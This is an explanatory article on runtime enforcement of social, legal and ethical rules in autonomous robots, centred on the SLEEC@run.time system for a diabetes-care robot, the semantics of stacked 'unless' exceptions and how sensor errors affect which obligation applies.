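# Runtime enforcement of ethical rules in autonomous robots: monitoring conditions, computing obligations and executing tasks

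## What it means to enforce ethical rules while a robot acts

Runtime enforcement of ethical rules is a technique from software engineering and robotics. Engineers add a separate layer of software to a robot. While the robot works, this layer monitors its situation, checks it against a set of written rules, works out what the rules require and gets the robot to do it. The rules cover matters such as privacy, consent and respectful treatment, and people agree on them before the robot goes into service. The robot keeps its own software for seeing, moving, speaking and planning.

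Such a layer does very little moral reasoning of its own. It checks whether certain conditions currently hold and outputs the response that people assigned to them beforehand. This makes it fairly easy to inspect, but it also means that a good outcome depends on the sensors reporting the situation correctly, the rules covering that situation, and the robot carrying out the layer's output.

The most fully developed system of this kind is SLEEC@run.time. SLEEC stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. A SLEEC rule has the form "if condition then obligation" and can include exceptions that begin with "unless". *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes the system in detail and applies it to a care robot.

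### A care robot and its nine rules

The robot is a humanoid in a rehabilitation centre whose patients have diabetes and must keep to a strict diet and training programme. Each patient wears a smartwatch that sends heart rate, activity and glucose trends only to the robot. During training, the robot counts repetitions through its camera, gives spoken feedback and shows exercises on a built-in tablet. At mealtimes, it reminds patients of their dietary plan. It collects their feedback and preferences by voice or on the tablet, and it can call a nurse or a physician when something looks wrong.

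Nine SLEEC rules govern how it does all this. Each has a scope, meaning the setting in which it applies.

| Rule | Scope | What it requires, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Start of training | Greet a patient who is ready, in the patient's own language, and begin; close the door for patients who care about privacy; if the room is too warm, ask permission to keep it open |
| S1a | Start of training | If the patient agrees to an open door, greet and begin |
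| S1b | Start of training | If the patient refuses and the room is too warm, close the door and alert the nurse |
| S2 | Training | When the patient is not exercising, show the next exercise after a minute; in some cases encourage, ask, or suspend the session and alert the nurse |
| S2a | Training | Encourage a patient who complains of tiredness, except one who prefers silence |
| S3 | Any time | Share training or medical data on request; without consent or authorisation, refuse and explain why |
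| S4 | Any time | Explain why the patient cannot eat between meals; if glucose is low, give an approved snack and inform the nurse |
| S5 | Mealtime | Remind a patient who is not ready to eat; respond differently to sleep and to a risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar) |
| S6 | Mealtime | Deliver the meal; explain the diet to a patient who wants something else, and in some cases bring an approved alternative |

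De Sanctis and colleagues also record which principles each part of a rule supports and which it undermines. For example, they mark refusing a request for food between meals as protecting the patient's health but somewhat undermining autonomy and dignity.

The robot's ordinary software carries out its mission of training and feeding patients, and the rules do not set that mission. The same software handles severe physical emergencies during exercise, which De Sanctis and colleagues place outside the SLEEC rules.

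### Checking a design, observing a run, stepping in

Suppose a visitor asks the robot for a patient's glucose readings, and the patient has not consented. Rule S3 forbids the robot to share them. How could engineers make sure that it doesn't?

Developers can verify the robot's design before it enters the ward. They describe its software as a mathematical model and use a tool to search the model's possible runs for one in which the robot sends readings without consent. If the search finds none, the result holds for every run of the model, a guarantee that observing a real robot cannot provide. But the guarantee applies only to the model, and a busy ward will produce situations that nobody modelled. Verification also takes more computation as software grows, because the number of states to search explodes, as Cassar (2018) points out in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*.

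In runtime verification, a monitor receives events while the robot is running (a request came in, there is no consent on file, readings went out) and checks them against the rule. Cassar calls this role passive because the monitor flags a violation but does not change the system's behaviour. Staff at the centre find out what happened and can tell the patient, but by then the visitor has seen the readings.

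Runtime enforcement means that the software intervenes. In the form Cassar describes, the enforcer is a proxy that the system's actions pass through, so it can suppress a wrong action or insert a missing one before the violation occurs. Such an enforcer would hold back the readings and have the robot explain the refusal. Safety engineers already use layers of this general kind. *Safe-ROS* (2025) describes one for a robot that inspects nuclear sites. The layer enforces a single requirement, that the robot must stop when it gets too close to an obstacle.

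Cassar also distinguishes runtime adaptation, in which the monitor may let a violation happen and then change something to limit the damage or prevent a repeat. For example, after the leak it might cut off the visitor's access. *Towards Runtime Adaptation of Actor Systems* (2017) notes that the literature often blurs the distinction between adaptation and enforcement, and that adaptation can amount to enforcement if it anticipates misbehaviour early enough.

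Engineers can combine these methods. De Sanctis and colleagues check their formal version of the rules for errors and conflicts at design time, then run that same version on the robot. The design-time check covers only the rules, not the rest of the robot's software.

### How a robot's software fits together

A robot like this one runs many programs at once. Some turn raw sensor signals into usable information, such as a count of squats, while others plan. The behaviour manager matters most for enforcement. It plans the robot's tasks and sends them to the programs that handle low-level execution, which drive the actuators (the motors, loudspeaker and screen).

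Many robots connect these programs through ROS (Robot Operating System), a common robotics software platform whose current generation is ROS 2. Each program runs as a node, and nodes exchange messages over named channels called topics. When a node publishes a message to a topic, every node subscribed to that topic receives it. If the camera node publishes repetition counts, an ethics monitor can subscribe to them without any change to the camera's code. This is largely why engineers can attach an enforcement layer to an existing robot from outside.

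ROS 2 nodes can also communicate through services and actions. A service is a single request with a single response. An action suits work that takes time, such as driving to a room. One node sends a goal, and another accepts or rejects it, reports progress and returns a result.

*ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) shows that intervening in a robot's messages is harder than observing them. The paper's tool places a monitor between ROS 2 nodes, and the user sets each channel to "log" or "filter" in the configuration file. Logging stores events for later analysis, so it is runtime verification. Filtering makes the monitor wait for a verdict on each message before forwarding it, which allows enforcement. However, dropping a bad message is not enough. If the monitor drops a request to start an action, the node that sent it is left waiting for an answer, so the monitor has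 to send back a proper rejection. If the robot has already accepted the goal, suppressing its progress reports hides the problem without stopping the robot, so the monitor has to send a cancellation for that goal.

Paltrinieri and Ferrando demonstrate this on a simulated robot with wheels and an arm. Their monitor lets the robot drive only when the arm is in a safe position. While the robot is driving, the monitor rejects new goals that would move the arm or open the gripper. They did this without modifying the navigation or arm software.

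### The MAPE-K loop

Software that adjusts a running system usually follows a loop called MAPE-K (monitor, analyse, plan and execute, over shared knowledge). In a data centre, for example, the loop measures the load on the machines (monitor), finds that it is unusually light (analyse), chooses some redundant processes to switch off (plan) and switches them off (execute). The knowledge is the information these steps share, such as the limits that count as "light". The loop manages the system from outside while the system continues its ordinary work.

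SLEEC@run.time has this shape, but with three components for the four steps. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime*, give the shortest account of it:

- The monitor takes data from the robot's sensors and converts them into the conditions that the rules use.
- The enforcer covers both analysis and planning: it evaluates the rules on the current conditions and outputs the obligations that apply.
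- The executor translates obligations into tasks and asks the robot to carry them out.

The enforcer can do the analysis and the planning in one step because a SLEEC rule contains both the situation to detect and the response to give. For example, a program that evaluates "If the patient asks for food outside mealtime, then explain" checks whether the patient has made such a request and, if so, determines that the robot must explain. This is planning only in a limited sense, since the enforcer does not search through possible courses of action or compare their results. The executor and the robot's own planner work out how to perform the obligation.

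The shared knowledge is mainly the runtime model, an executable formal version of the rules. De Sanctis and colleagues write it as an Abstract State Machine, which formally describes a system's states and the if-then updates that lead from one state to the next. Outside this model, the monitor holds the mapping from sensor data to conditions, and the executor holds the mapping from obligations to actions this particular robot can perform.

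The parts do not all have to run on the robot. In GSSI Robotics' *Replication Package*, the monitor and the executor run as ROS 2 nodes, while the enforcer and the program that executes the runtime model run in separate software containers. In the team's main experiments, the whole enforcement subsystem ran on an external workstation and communicated with the robot over Wi-Fi.

### One cycle from start to finish

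Say the programme asks a patient for twelve squats, and she stops after seven. It is training time.

The robot's camera software detects that she is standing still and has done too few repetitions. The monitor reads this and sets "the user is exercising" to false and "the user did fewer repetitions than expected" to true. It then publishes the updated conditions on a channel to which the enforcer subscribes.

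A change in the conditions triggers the enforcer, which has the runtime model execute one step that evaluates all the rules. The rules about medical data and meals produce nothing because nobody has asked for data or is waiting for a meal. Rule S2 does apply. Her not exercising would by itself lead to the next exercise after a minute's rest, but the short count activates an exception that replaces this with an obligation to encourage the user. The enforcer sends this obligation to the executor.

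The executor looks up the tasks that "encourage" stands for on this robot, which might be speaking a sentence and showing something on the tablet, and passes them to the behaviour manager. The behaviour manager gives them priority over its earlier plans, and the robot tells the patient that she can manage the last five. In the team's tests, computing the obligation after a condition changed took 76 milliseconds on average, so she would not notice a delay.

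If she still doesn't move, the condition that she has already been encouraged now holds, so the next cycle yields a different obligation and the robot asks her on the tablet how she would like to go on. If she has a physical problem from the exercise, the robot tells her that the session is suspended and alerts the nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues ordered the exceptions this way to keep the robot's response in proportion to the situation. They also tried rule S2 on a real humanoid robot called ARI.

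SLEEC@run.time is only partly enforcement in Cassar's sense. It reacts to changed conditions by sending tasks and does not intercept what the robot does. De Sanctis and colleagues caption the mechanism "enforcement by self-adaptation", and they define an enforcer more broadly, as a component that observes a system and modifies its behaviour so that it complies with a specification. The difference is harmless when the patient stops early, because her pause breaks no rule and the only possible breach would be the robot failing to respond to it. The visitor who wants glucose readings is a harder case. The obligation to refuse has to reach the behaviour manager before the robot's ordinary software answers, and if it arrives late, there is no proxy to block the answer.

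### Where the idea came from

The loop comes from autonomic computing, a programme for computer systems that manage themselves. Its standard reference is a January 2003 article by Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess, which De Sanctis and colleagues cite for MAPE-K.

The enforcer has separate origins in computer security, where researchers asked which policies a monitor could impose on an untrusted program. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) belongs to this line of research and builds on a distinction between actions that a monitor can suppress or insert and actions that it can only observe. This distinction applies well to care robots, since software can stop the robot from speaking but can only observe what the patient does.

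Ethical rules entered this field in 2009, when Ronald Arkin and colleagues proposed the ethical governor, a component to block unlawful uses of lethal force by armed robots. The care robot's rules originate in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022), which sets out a method for turning broad principles such as dignity into rules that a particular machine can follow. Its example is a robot that helps people dress. The steps are to map principles to the robot's capabilities, draft simple rules, identify concerns and conflicts, and refine the drafts by adding exceptions. According to De Sanctis and colleagues, most of the work that followed concentrated on writing such rules formally and checking them, and did not run them on a robot.

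That changed in the spring of 2026, with several publications that could count as early work. In March, *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) described SLEEC rules as runtime guardrails for ALMI, an assistive robot. The rules covered mealtime notifications, smoke alarms and falls. De Sanctis and colleagues presented SLEEC@run.time at a conference in April, using a firefighting drone as the example, and wrote up the care robot the same month.

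*Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems* (Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) introduced CO-SLEEC in May. Three of its six authors also worked on SLEEC@run.time, so it is hardly independent confirmation, but the design is quite different. CO-SLEEC uses context-oriented programming, in which a program switches between variants of the same function as its circumstances change. *Context-Oriented Programming* (Salvaneschi, Ghezzi and Pradella, 2011) had already fitted this style into the MAPE-K loop. Each exception in a rule becomes another variant of the robot's own task code. When the patient stops early, CO-SLEEC selects a variant already in the training task that encourages her, so no outside component has to send the robot a new task.

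## How an ethical rule with exceptions is written and read

Most of the people who draft SLEEC rules are not programmers. The notation therefore stays close to English, but it must also give the robot's software one definite answer in every situation. In the notation of De Sanctis and colleagues, rule S2, which covers the patient who stops after seven squats, looks roughly like this:

```
SCOPE training time
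RULE S2
IF the patient is not exercising
   THEN show the next exercise AFTER 1 minute
UNLESS she did too few repetitions
   IN WHICH CASE encourage her
UNLESS the robot has already encouraged her
   IN WHICH CASE ask her on the tablet how to go on
UNLESS she has a physical problem from the exercises
   IN WHICH CASE tell her the session is suspended AND alert the nurse
```

The scope is optional. A rule without one, such as S3 on sharing medical data, applies at any time. The "if ... then ..." part is the base rule. Each "unless ... in which case ..." pair below it is a hedge clause, which replaces the obligation with a different one. A rule can have any number of hedge clauses, including none, and their order matters.

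A condition can be one statement or several combined with AND, OR and NOT. It can also compare numbers. The care robot's software, for example, classes a room as too warm from 26°C. An obligation consists of one or more actions that the robot is able to perform. If they are joined by AND, it must perform them all. AFTER delays an action, as with the minute's rest in S2. WITHIN sets a deadline, and OTHERWISE gives the action to perform if the robot misses it. In rule S5, for instance, the robot has five minutes to gently wake a patient who is asleep at mealtime. Otherwise it must alert the nurse.

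### What the time limits mean exactly

De Sanctis and colleagues present their notation as a description of what rules look like, not as a complete grammar for a computer. They adapted it from the stricter SLEEC domain-specific language, a small formal language made only for writing such rules. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) defines that language in full. A SLEEC rule starts from an event, which happens at an instant, such as a camera starting to record. Its conditions test values that the robot can look up at any time, such as the temperature or whether a person is nearby. An "unless" in this language can also come without a replacement obligation, in which case the rule requires nothing when the "unless" condition holds.

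*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines how deadlines work. Suppose an obligation to do *e* within time *t* arises at moment *m*. The robot fulfils it by doing *e* at any point from *m* to *m* + *t*, and violates it at *m* + *t* if it has not done so. A prohibition, "not *e* within *t*", covers the same interval, and the robot violates it the first time it does *e*. If an "otherwise" clause gives a fallback for a missed deadline, the fallback's time limit starts at the violation, not at the original event.

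*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* gives a rule for the assistive robot ALMI about a person lying on the floor. The robot must call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case the response is "not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes". In the SLEEC language, this response forbids the call for four minutes and then lapses, though a reader could easily take it to mean that there is no hurry. Getir Yaman and colleagues require a time limit on every prohibition, because without one the robot could never perform the action again. The care robot's rules have no such limits. For example, S3 forbids the robot to share data without consent but does not specify when the prohibition ends.

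Feng and colleagues check a rule's condition when the triggering event occurs. One of their rules obliges a robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, unless the user is underdressed. If she is dressed when she asks but starts changing ten minutes later, the robot still has to open the curtains by the deadline. Someone writing such a rule carefully would want a shorter deadline, or a second check just before the robot acts.

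### From privacy to a rule about curtains

Townsend and colleagues also used curtains as an example. The finished rule has three layers:

- When the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it should open them.
- If the user is undressed, it should instead leave them closed and explain why.
- If the user is highly distressed, it should open them.

The team add exceptions to a rule one at a time, checking for new conflicts after each. Their first draft has the robot open the curtains when the user asks, because this respects the user's wishes. But open curtains can violate the privacy of someone who is undressed, so they add an exception. Refusing a person in acute distress could do more harm than the exposure would, so they add another exception for that case. They stop when they find no new conflicts.

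A robot cannot detect privacy, so the team has to replace it with something observable, which *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* calls a proxy. In the curtain rule, the proxy for privacy is the user being undressed. For ALMI, the proxy for autonomy is the user's assent, which the robot can detect through voice recognition. This is how respect for autonomy came to be written as an exception about emergency calls.

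A proxy covers fewer cases than its principle. If a dressed patient asks the robot to open the curtains while someone else in the room is changing, the curtain rule still has the robot open them, because it checks only whether the user who asked is dressed. More rounds of the loop might catch this case. Sometimes the remedy is instead to add a sensor that a rule needs or remove a capability that causes trouble. If developers find no stable combination of capabilities and rules, the ALMI paper recommends that they stop the project.

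### What "unless" means

Before a computer can evaluate the curtain rule, somebody has to decide what "unless" means. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, start with the sentence "the robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed". They argue that it means only that the robot opens the curtains if the user is dressed. If it also meant that the robot doesn't open them when she is undressed, "unless" would be what logicians call an exclusive or. Exactly one of the two statements "the robot opens the curtains" and "the user is undressed" would then be true.

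They argue from ordinary sentences about a woman named Ana. "Ana is in Florence unless she is in Rome" does seem to imply that if she is in Rome, she is not in Florence. But listeners supply that part themselves, because they know that nobody can be in two cities at once. Now take "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". A speaker can add that if Ana is in Rome she may still attend remotely, and there is no contradiction. The philosopher Paul Grice used this as a test: if a speaker can cancel a suggestion without contradicting herself, it was never part of what the words meant. What survives is "if Ana is not in Rome, she attends the meeting". The logician W. V. O. Quine had read "unless" in the same way. So:

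*A unless B* means *if not B, then A*.

This definition has an odd consequence. It makes "A unless B" equivalent to plain "A or B", so the two halves can trade places, and "the user is undressed unless the robot opens the curtains" becomes as good a sentence as the original. Troquard and colleagues see no harm in this, because SLEEC rules as Townsend and colleagues write them add "in which case". The full construction gets a second half:

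*A unless B in which case C* means *if not B, then A; and if B, then C*.

Here A and B are no longer interchangeable.

The argument matters once a rule has more than one exception. If "unless the user is undressed" already forbade the robot to open the curtains for an undressed user, the later clause about distress would contradict it. On Quine's reading, "unless" doesn't specify what the robot should do when the user is undressed, so later clauses can specify it without contradiction.

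An "unless" clause also doesn't forbid the action it exempts. Feng and colleagues rewrite their rule as "when the user asks and is not underdressed, open the curtains within 30 minutes". If she is underdressed, the rule requires nothing, so a robot that opens the curtains anyway still complies. A team that wants the curtains to stay closed has to write an explicit prohibition. For example, a rule in *SLEECinFRET* (Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard, 2026) explicitly obliges the robot not to open a window.

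For the full curtain rule, Troquard and colleagues first clear up an ambiguity: the user "tells" the robot to do something and the robot "tells" the user something, which are a request and a statement. They then assign a letter to each piece of information. The robot's sensors settle whether the user asks (*a*), is dressed (*d*) and is highly distressed (*h*). The other letters stand for obligations: to open the curtains (*o*), not to open them (*n*) and to say why (*s*). With ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not" and → for "if ... then", the rule comes out as

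(*a* ∧ *d* → *o*) ∧ (*a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ ¬*h* → *n* ∧ *s*) ∧ (*a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ *h* → *o*)

When a dressed user asks the robot to open the curtains, it opens them. If the user is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and gives an explanation, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

### Two readings of stacked exceptions

In this formula the distress clause makes a difference only if the user is undressed. That follows from where Troquard and colleagues put the brackets. Write T for the condition of the base rule, E1 and E2 for the conditions of the exceptions, and O0, O1 and O2 for the obligations. They place each exception inside the one before it:

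```
IF T THEN (O0 UNLESS E1 IN WHICH CASE (O1 UNLESS E2 IN WHICH CASE O2))
```

Applying a rule on this nested reading means going down the list of exceptions and stopping at the first one that is false. The obligation just above it applies, and any exception further down is irrelevant, even if it is true. The care robot's runtime model builds rules this way from a template named r_SLEEC, which gives O0 if T holds and E1 does not, O1 if T and E1 hold and E2 does not, and O2 only if T, E1 and E2 all hold.

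Getir Yaman and colleagues group the clauses differently:

```
IF T THEN ((O0 UNLESS E1 IN WHICH CASE O1) UNLESS E2 IN WHICH CASE O2)
```

Now the last exception is outermost and overrides everything inside the inner brackets. Applying the rule means checking the exceptions from the bottom up until one is true. Its obligation then applies, regardless of the exceptions above it. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* describes the language in the same way: the outermost exception takes precedence, and if it has no response attached, the rule does not apply.

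Under the formal definition, a later exception can apply even when an earlier one does not. Getir Yaman and colleagues give the example of a firefighting drone that must sound an alarm when its camera starts, unless a person is nearby, in which case it must fly home, unless the temperature is above 35°C, in which case the rule requires nothing. Their formal version tests the temperature before it tests for a person, so above 35°C the drone has no duty to sound the alarm, even if nobody is nearby. If the temperature exception were nested inside the person exception, the drone would have that duty, because the temperature would be tested only when a person was nearby.

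The readings agree whenever the true exceptions form an unbroken run from the top of the list, or when none is true. With *n* exceptions, that covers *n* + 1 of the 2ⁿ possible combinations. Two exceptions leave one combination in four where the readings can differ. Three leave four in eight, and four leave eleven in sixteen. (Some combinations may be impossible in practice, and two clauses may happen to require the same thing.)

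Troquard and colleagues mention the other bracketing in a footnote as a possible alternative. De Sanctis and colleagues are less clear. They write that the last clause takes priority over the others, which sounds like the outermost reading. They give one example in which only the first exception is true and another in which both are. In both examples, no true exception follows a false one, so they fit either reading. Only the r_SLEEC template shows which reading the robot uses.

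The curtain rule does not distinguish the two readings. It has two exceptions, so the readings could differ only when the user is dressed and highly distressed. In that case the robot opens the curtains on both readings, because the base rule applies on the nested reading and the distress clause applies on the outermost reading. Troquard and colleagues run this case through their formula and get the right answer, but any rule whose last exception restores the original obligation would pass that test on both readings.

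### Rule S2 in eight situations

S2 has three exceptions with different obligations. Suppose it is training time and the patient is not exercising, so the base rule's condition holds. The exceptions can then be true or false in eight combinations.

| Too few repetitions | Already encouraged | Physical problem | Nested reading | Outermost reading | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | show next exercise | show next exercise | yes |
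| no | no | yes | show next exercise | suspend, alert nurse | **no** |
| no | yes | no | show next exercise | ask on tablet | **no** |
| no | yes | yes | show next exercise | suspend, alert nurse | **no** |
| yes | no | no | encourage | encourage | yes |
| yes | no | yes | encourage | suspend, alert nurse | **no** |
| yes | yes | no | ask on tablet | ask on tablet | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | suspend, alert nurse | suspend, alert nurse | yes |

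In the second row, the most troubling case, a patient has finished all twelve squats and her knee hurts. On the nested reading, the first exception, for too few repetitions, does not apply, so the test stops there and the robot shows her the next exercise after a minute's rest. On the outermost reading, the robot suspends the session and alerts the nurse.

De Sanctis and colleagues want the robot to check for a physical problem only after it has encouraged the patient. They intend this to keep the response proportionate, distinguish a lapse of motivation from a real difficulty, and avoid interrupting sessions needlessly. This makes some sense in the sixth row, where a patient has stopped early because of pain. The robot encourages her once, and if she still doesn't move, the next evaluation reaches the clause about physical problems and the robot alerts the nurse. But the patient who has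 finished her squats has no lapse of motivation to rule out, and under S2 the robot won't alert a nurse for her until she falls short in a later exercise.

The decision to leave severe physical problems to the robot's mission logic is reasonable for a patient who collapses, but much less adequate for one with a sore knee. S2 contains a clause for physical problems caused by the exercises, so the rule was evidently meant to deal with some of them, but it doesn't cover the patient who did everything she was asked to do.

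The outermost reading can do worse in cases like the third row, where a patient stopped at seven, the robot encouraged her, and she went on to finish the set. If the robot still counts her as "already encouraged", she rests for a minute and moves on under the nested reading, but under the outermost reading the robot asks her on the tablet how she would like to continue, as if she had given up.

### Low blood sugar at mealtime

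Rule S5 applies at mealtime when a patient is not yet ready to eat. The base rule is to remind her. If she is asleep, the robot should wake her gently within five minutes or else alert the nurse. If she is in REM sleep, it should let her sleep and inform the nurse. In the last exception, the patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia and the robot should alert the nurse.

If the patient is awake and at risk, the robot alerts the nurse under the outermost reading. Under the nested reading, the first exception doesn't apply because the patient isn't asleep, so the robot reminds her to eat. If she is in a lighter stage of sleep, the nested reading gives the robot up to five minutes to wake her before it has to call anyone. It requires an immediate alert only if she is in REM sleep. De Sanctis and colleagues marked this clause as protecting patients from the harm of hypoglycaemia, and it is hard to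 see why they would want it to depend on REM sleep.

A reminder to eat is of some use to someone whose blood sugar is falling. The robot's ordinary software might also alert staff, since its listed capabilities include reporting anomalies in the smartwatch data. But the other SLEEC rules would not help her. S4 mentions low glucose, but applies only outside mealtimes and only if the patient asks for food.

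Other rules in the same set work better under the nested reading. In S6, the robot delivers the planned meal. If the patient wants something outside her diet, the robot explains the diet and still delivers the planned meal, unless her training results allow a change or she is particularly distressed, in which case it brings a different approved dish. A distressed patient who is content with the planned meal receives it under the nested reading, but under the outermost reading the robot brings her a different dish that she didn't ask for.

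S1, on starting a training session, would hardly work at all on the outermost reading. Its last exception has the robot do nothing if it has not asked for permission to keep the door open. Most patients give it no reason to ask, so the outermost reading would leave them waiting with no greeting and no session. (The published wording is probably a slip in any case. Even on the nested reading, a robot in an overheated room asks a patient who cares about privacy for permission only if it has already asked.)

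### Writing the rule so that the reading is clear

In S2, the sensible result is a mixture. Whether the robot has already encouraged the patient should matter only if she did too few repetitions, while a physical problem should override everything else. The SLEEC language can express this, because Getir Yaman and colleagues let authors use curly brackets to mark which obligation an exception belongs to. Leaving out the timing and the exact syntax, S2 would become:

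```
show the next exercise
   unless too few repetitions then { encourage unless already encouraged then ask }
   unless physical problem then suspend and alert
```

The care robot's notation allows brackets only around conditions, but a rule writer can get the same result under the nested reading by widening the earlier exceptions. "She did too few repetitions" becomes "she did too few repetitions OR has a physical problem", and the same words are added to "the robot has already encouraged her". A patient in pain then meets every earlier condition, so the rule reaches the nurse clause. Adding "OR is at risk of hypoglycaemia" to the first two exceptions in S5 fixes that rule in the same way.

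These versions are clumsier to read. Getir Yaman and colleagues report that the lawyers, ethicists and other specialists they worked with strongly preferred "unless" to nested if-then-else statements, particularly for rules with several exceptions. But that preference does not show that everyone expects the same result from the wording, and a lawyer who reads S5 could easily assume that the hypoglycaemia clause covers every patient at risk.

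The software tools also differ in which reading they use. SLEECinFRET, which adds SLEEC rules to an existing tool for managing software requirements, extends the syntax of Getir Yaman and colleagues but uses the translation of Troquard and colleagues. Under this nested reading, it turns a rule with *n* exceptions into *n* + 1 separate requirements. If a team checks S2 with a tool built on the outermost reading and then runs the same text through r_SLEEC, the patient with the sore knee gets a nurse in the version they checked but another exercise in the version on the robot.

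## Turning sensor data into conditions a rule can test

The eight situations for rule S2 assume that the facts are already known, such as whether the patient did too few repetitions and whether she has a physical problem. A robot on a ward has only camera images, sound and smartwatch readings, and the monitor has to derive the facts from those. If it gets one wrong, the enforcer will apply the rule correctly but to the wrong situation.

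### From a reading to true or false

In SLEEC@run.time, the monitor consists of a probe and a condition processor. The probe collects data through the robot's existing interfaces, such as the channel where the camera software publishes its repetition count. It has no sensors or recognition software of its own, so it passes on any errors in the robot's perception. The condition processor then turns the data into the statements used in the rules. A clock reading of 12:40, for example, becomes "mealtime" if the centre serves lunch between 12:30 and 1:00.

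De Sanctis and colleagues handle room temperature slightly differently, putting the 26°C test in the runtime model itself. The test counts exactly 26 as too warm, but the comment next to it reads "Above 26 Celsius". At exactly 26, someone reading the comment would expect the robot to close the door for a patient who cares about privacy, while the code treats the room as too warm for that. This discrepancy hardly matters, but the written rule says only "too warm", so whoever picked 26 settled part of the rule's meaning. The same kind of choice matters a great deal for a condition like low glucose.

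The enforcer evaluates the rules only when a condition changes, and most single changes in the team's tests produced no obligation. Running only on changes saves computation, but it can cause three problems that the monitor has to handle. If the monitor sets a condition to true when a patient complains of being tired and doesn't later reset it to false, another complaint changes nothing and the enforcer doesn't run. Related conditions can also arrive at different times. If "not exercising" reaches the enforcer slightly before "too few repetitions", the model first yields the next exercise and yields encouragement only at the following step. Finally, a temperature that hovers around the threshold makes its condition flip back and forth, triggering a step each time. A monitor can avoid this as thermostats do, by using two thresholds, for instance switching the cooling on at 26 degrees and off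 only below 25.

### Kinds of condition

The care robot's nine rules mix conditions that a cheap sensor can settle with conditions that two attentive nurses might disagree about.

| Kind | Examples from the rules | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Measured value | The room is too warm; glucose is low | A sensor and a threshold |
| Recognised event or activity | The patient asks for food, complains of tiredness, is exercising, is asleep | Software that classifies speech, movement or smartwatch data |
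| Remembered history | The patient has already had encouragement; the robot asked for permission | A record, and a decision about when it lapses |
| Inferred mental state | The patient is particularly distressed; she cares about privacy | A judgement from her face, voice, words or past choices |
| Legal fact | The patient consented; the person asking has authorisation | An up-to-date record, and the identity of the person asking |

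Rules S4 and S5 have similar wording but involve different kinds of condition. S4 depends on whether the patient has a low glucose level, which the monitor can check by comparing a number with a limit. S5 depends on whether she is at risk of hypoglycaemia, which is a forecast. It also depends on whether she is in REM sleep, which the monitor would presumably have to estimate from the pulse and movements that her smartwatch records.

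For remembered conditions, the robot can keep a log of what it did, but S2 doesn't specify how long "already encouraged" stays true. If the record never lapses, a patient who needed encouragement on Monday goes straight to the tablet on Tuesday. The developers also have to choose when the record changes. If it changes when the enforcer outputs the obligation, and the loudspeaker then fails, the robot moves on to the next exception without having encouraged the patient.

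Detectors of mental states are hard to check. Engineers can compare a thermometer with a better thermometer, but to check a distress detector they need somebody's judgement of who was distressed, and the patient, her nurse and a stranger watching the video may all disagree. S6 makes this harder because it depends on whether the patient is "particularly" distressed, so the detector must also judge how distressed she is.

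A robot has to look up a patient's consent in a record, because a camera cannot detect it. The consent is recorded for a particular purpose, and the patient can withdraw it. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* points out that consent may need renewing only over days or weeks, while a robot processes sensor data in fractions of a second, so developers have to decide how often to refresh each value. If the monitor reads the consent file once a day and a patient withdraws consent at noon, the robot will rely on the old consent until the next reading. Checking authorisation requires both a record and perception. The file may list the patient's physician, but the robot still has to use face recognition, voice recognition or a badge to establish that the person in front of it is that physician.

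De Sanctis and colleagues give no accuracy figures for any of these conditions, and their tests supplied the conditions by simulation. This is common in the field. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) surveyed the main systems of the time, including the ethical governor. They found that the published case studies concentrated on reasoning about the evidence, which was either gathered in very simple ways or taken ready-made from an "oracle". They propose a separate evidence-gathering component for each ethical concern, since a simulation that predicts collisions is little help in judging a threat to somebody's autonomy.

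### How small errors add up

Rule S2 uses four conditions, one in its base rule and one in each of its three exceptions. If the monitor got each condition right 95% of the time (an illustrative figure), independently of the others, it would get all four right only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

The robot can still do the right thing when one condition is wrong, because on the nested reading it stops at the first false exception and ignores the rest. How much can go wrong therefore depends on the patient:

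- She has finished her squats and is standing still. The robot needs two correct conditions to show the next exercise, which happens 90% of the time.
- She stopped at seven and nobody has encouraged her yet. The robot needs three correct conditions, and encourages her 86% of the time.
- She stopped early, has had encouragement and is in pain. The robot needs all four, and alerts the nurse 81% of the time.

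Perception errors therefore block the rule's most serious obligation more often than any other. On the outermost reading, the nurse alert would need only two correct conditions, but the routine step of moving on to the next exercise would need all four.

Real errors are rarely independent. The same camera supplies both "exercising" and the repetition count, so a visitor who blocks its view can make both wrong at once. If each condition is still right 95% of the time, overlapping errors raise the chance that all four are right, to at most 95%, and that chance can never fall below 80%. The independent case is close to this minimum. But errors that occur together can also combine into a plausible but false reading. With the camera blocked, a patient who is still squatting can register as standing still with too few repetitions, so the robot encourages her to do what she is already doing. If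 the view stays blocked, the robot next asks her on the tablet how she would like to continue, as though she had ignored the encouragement.

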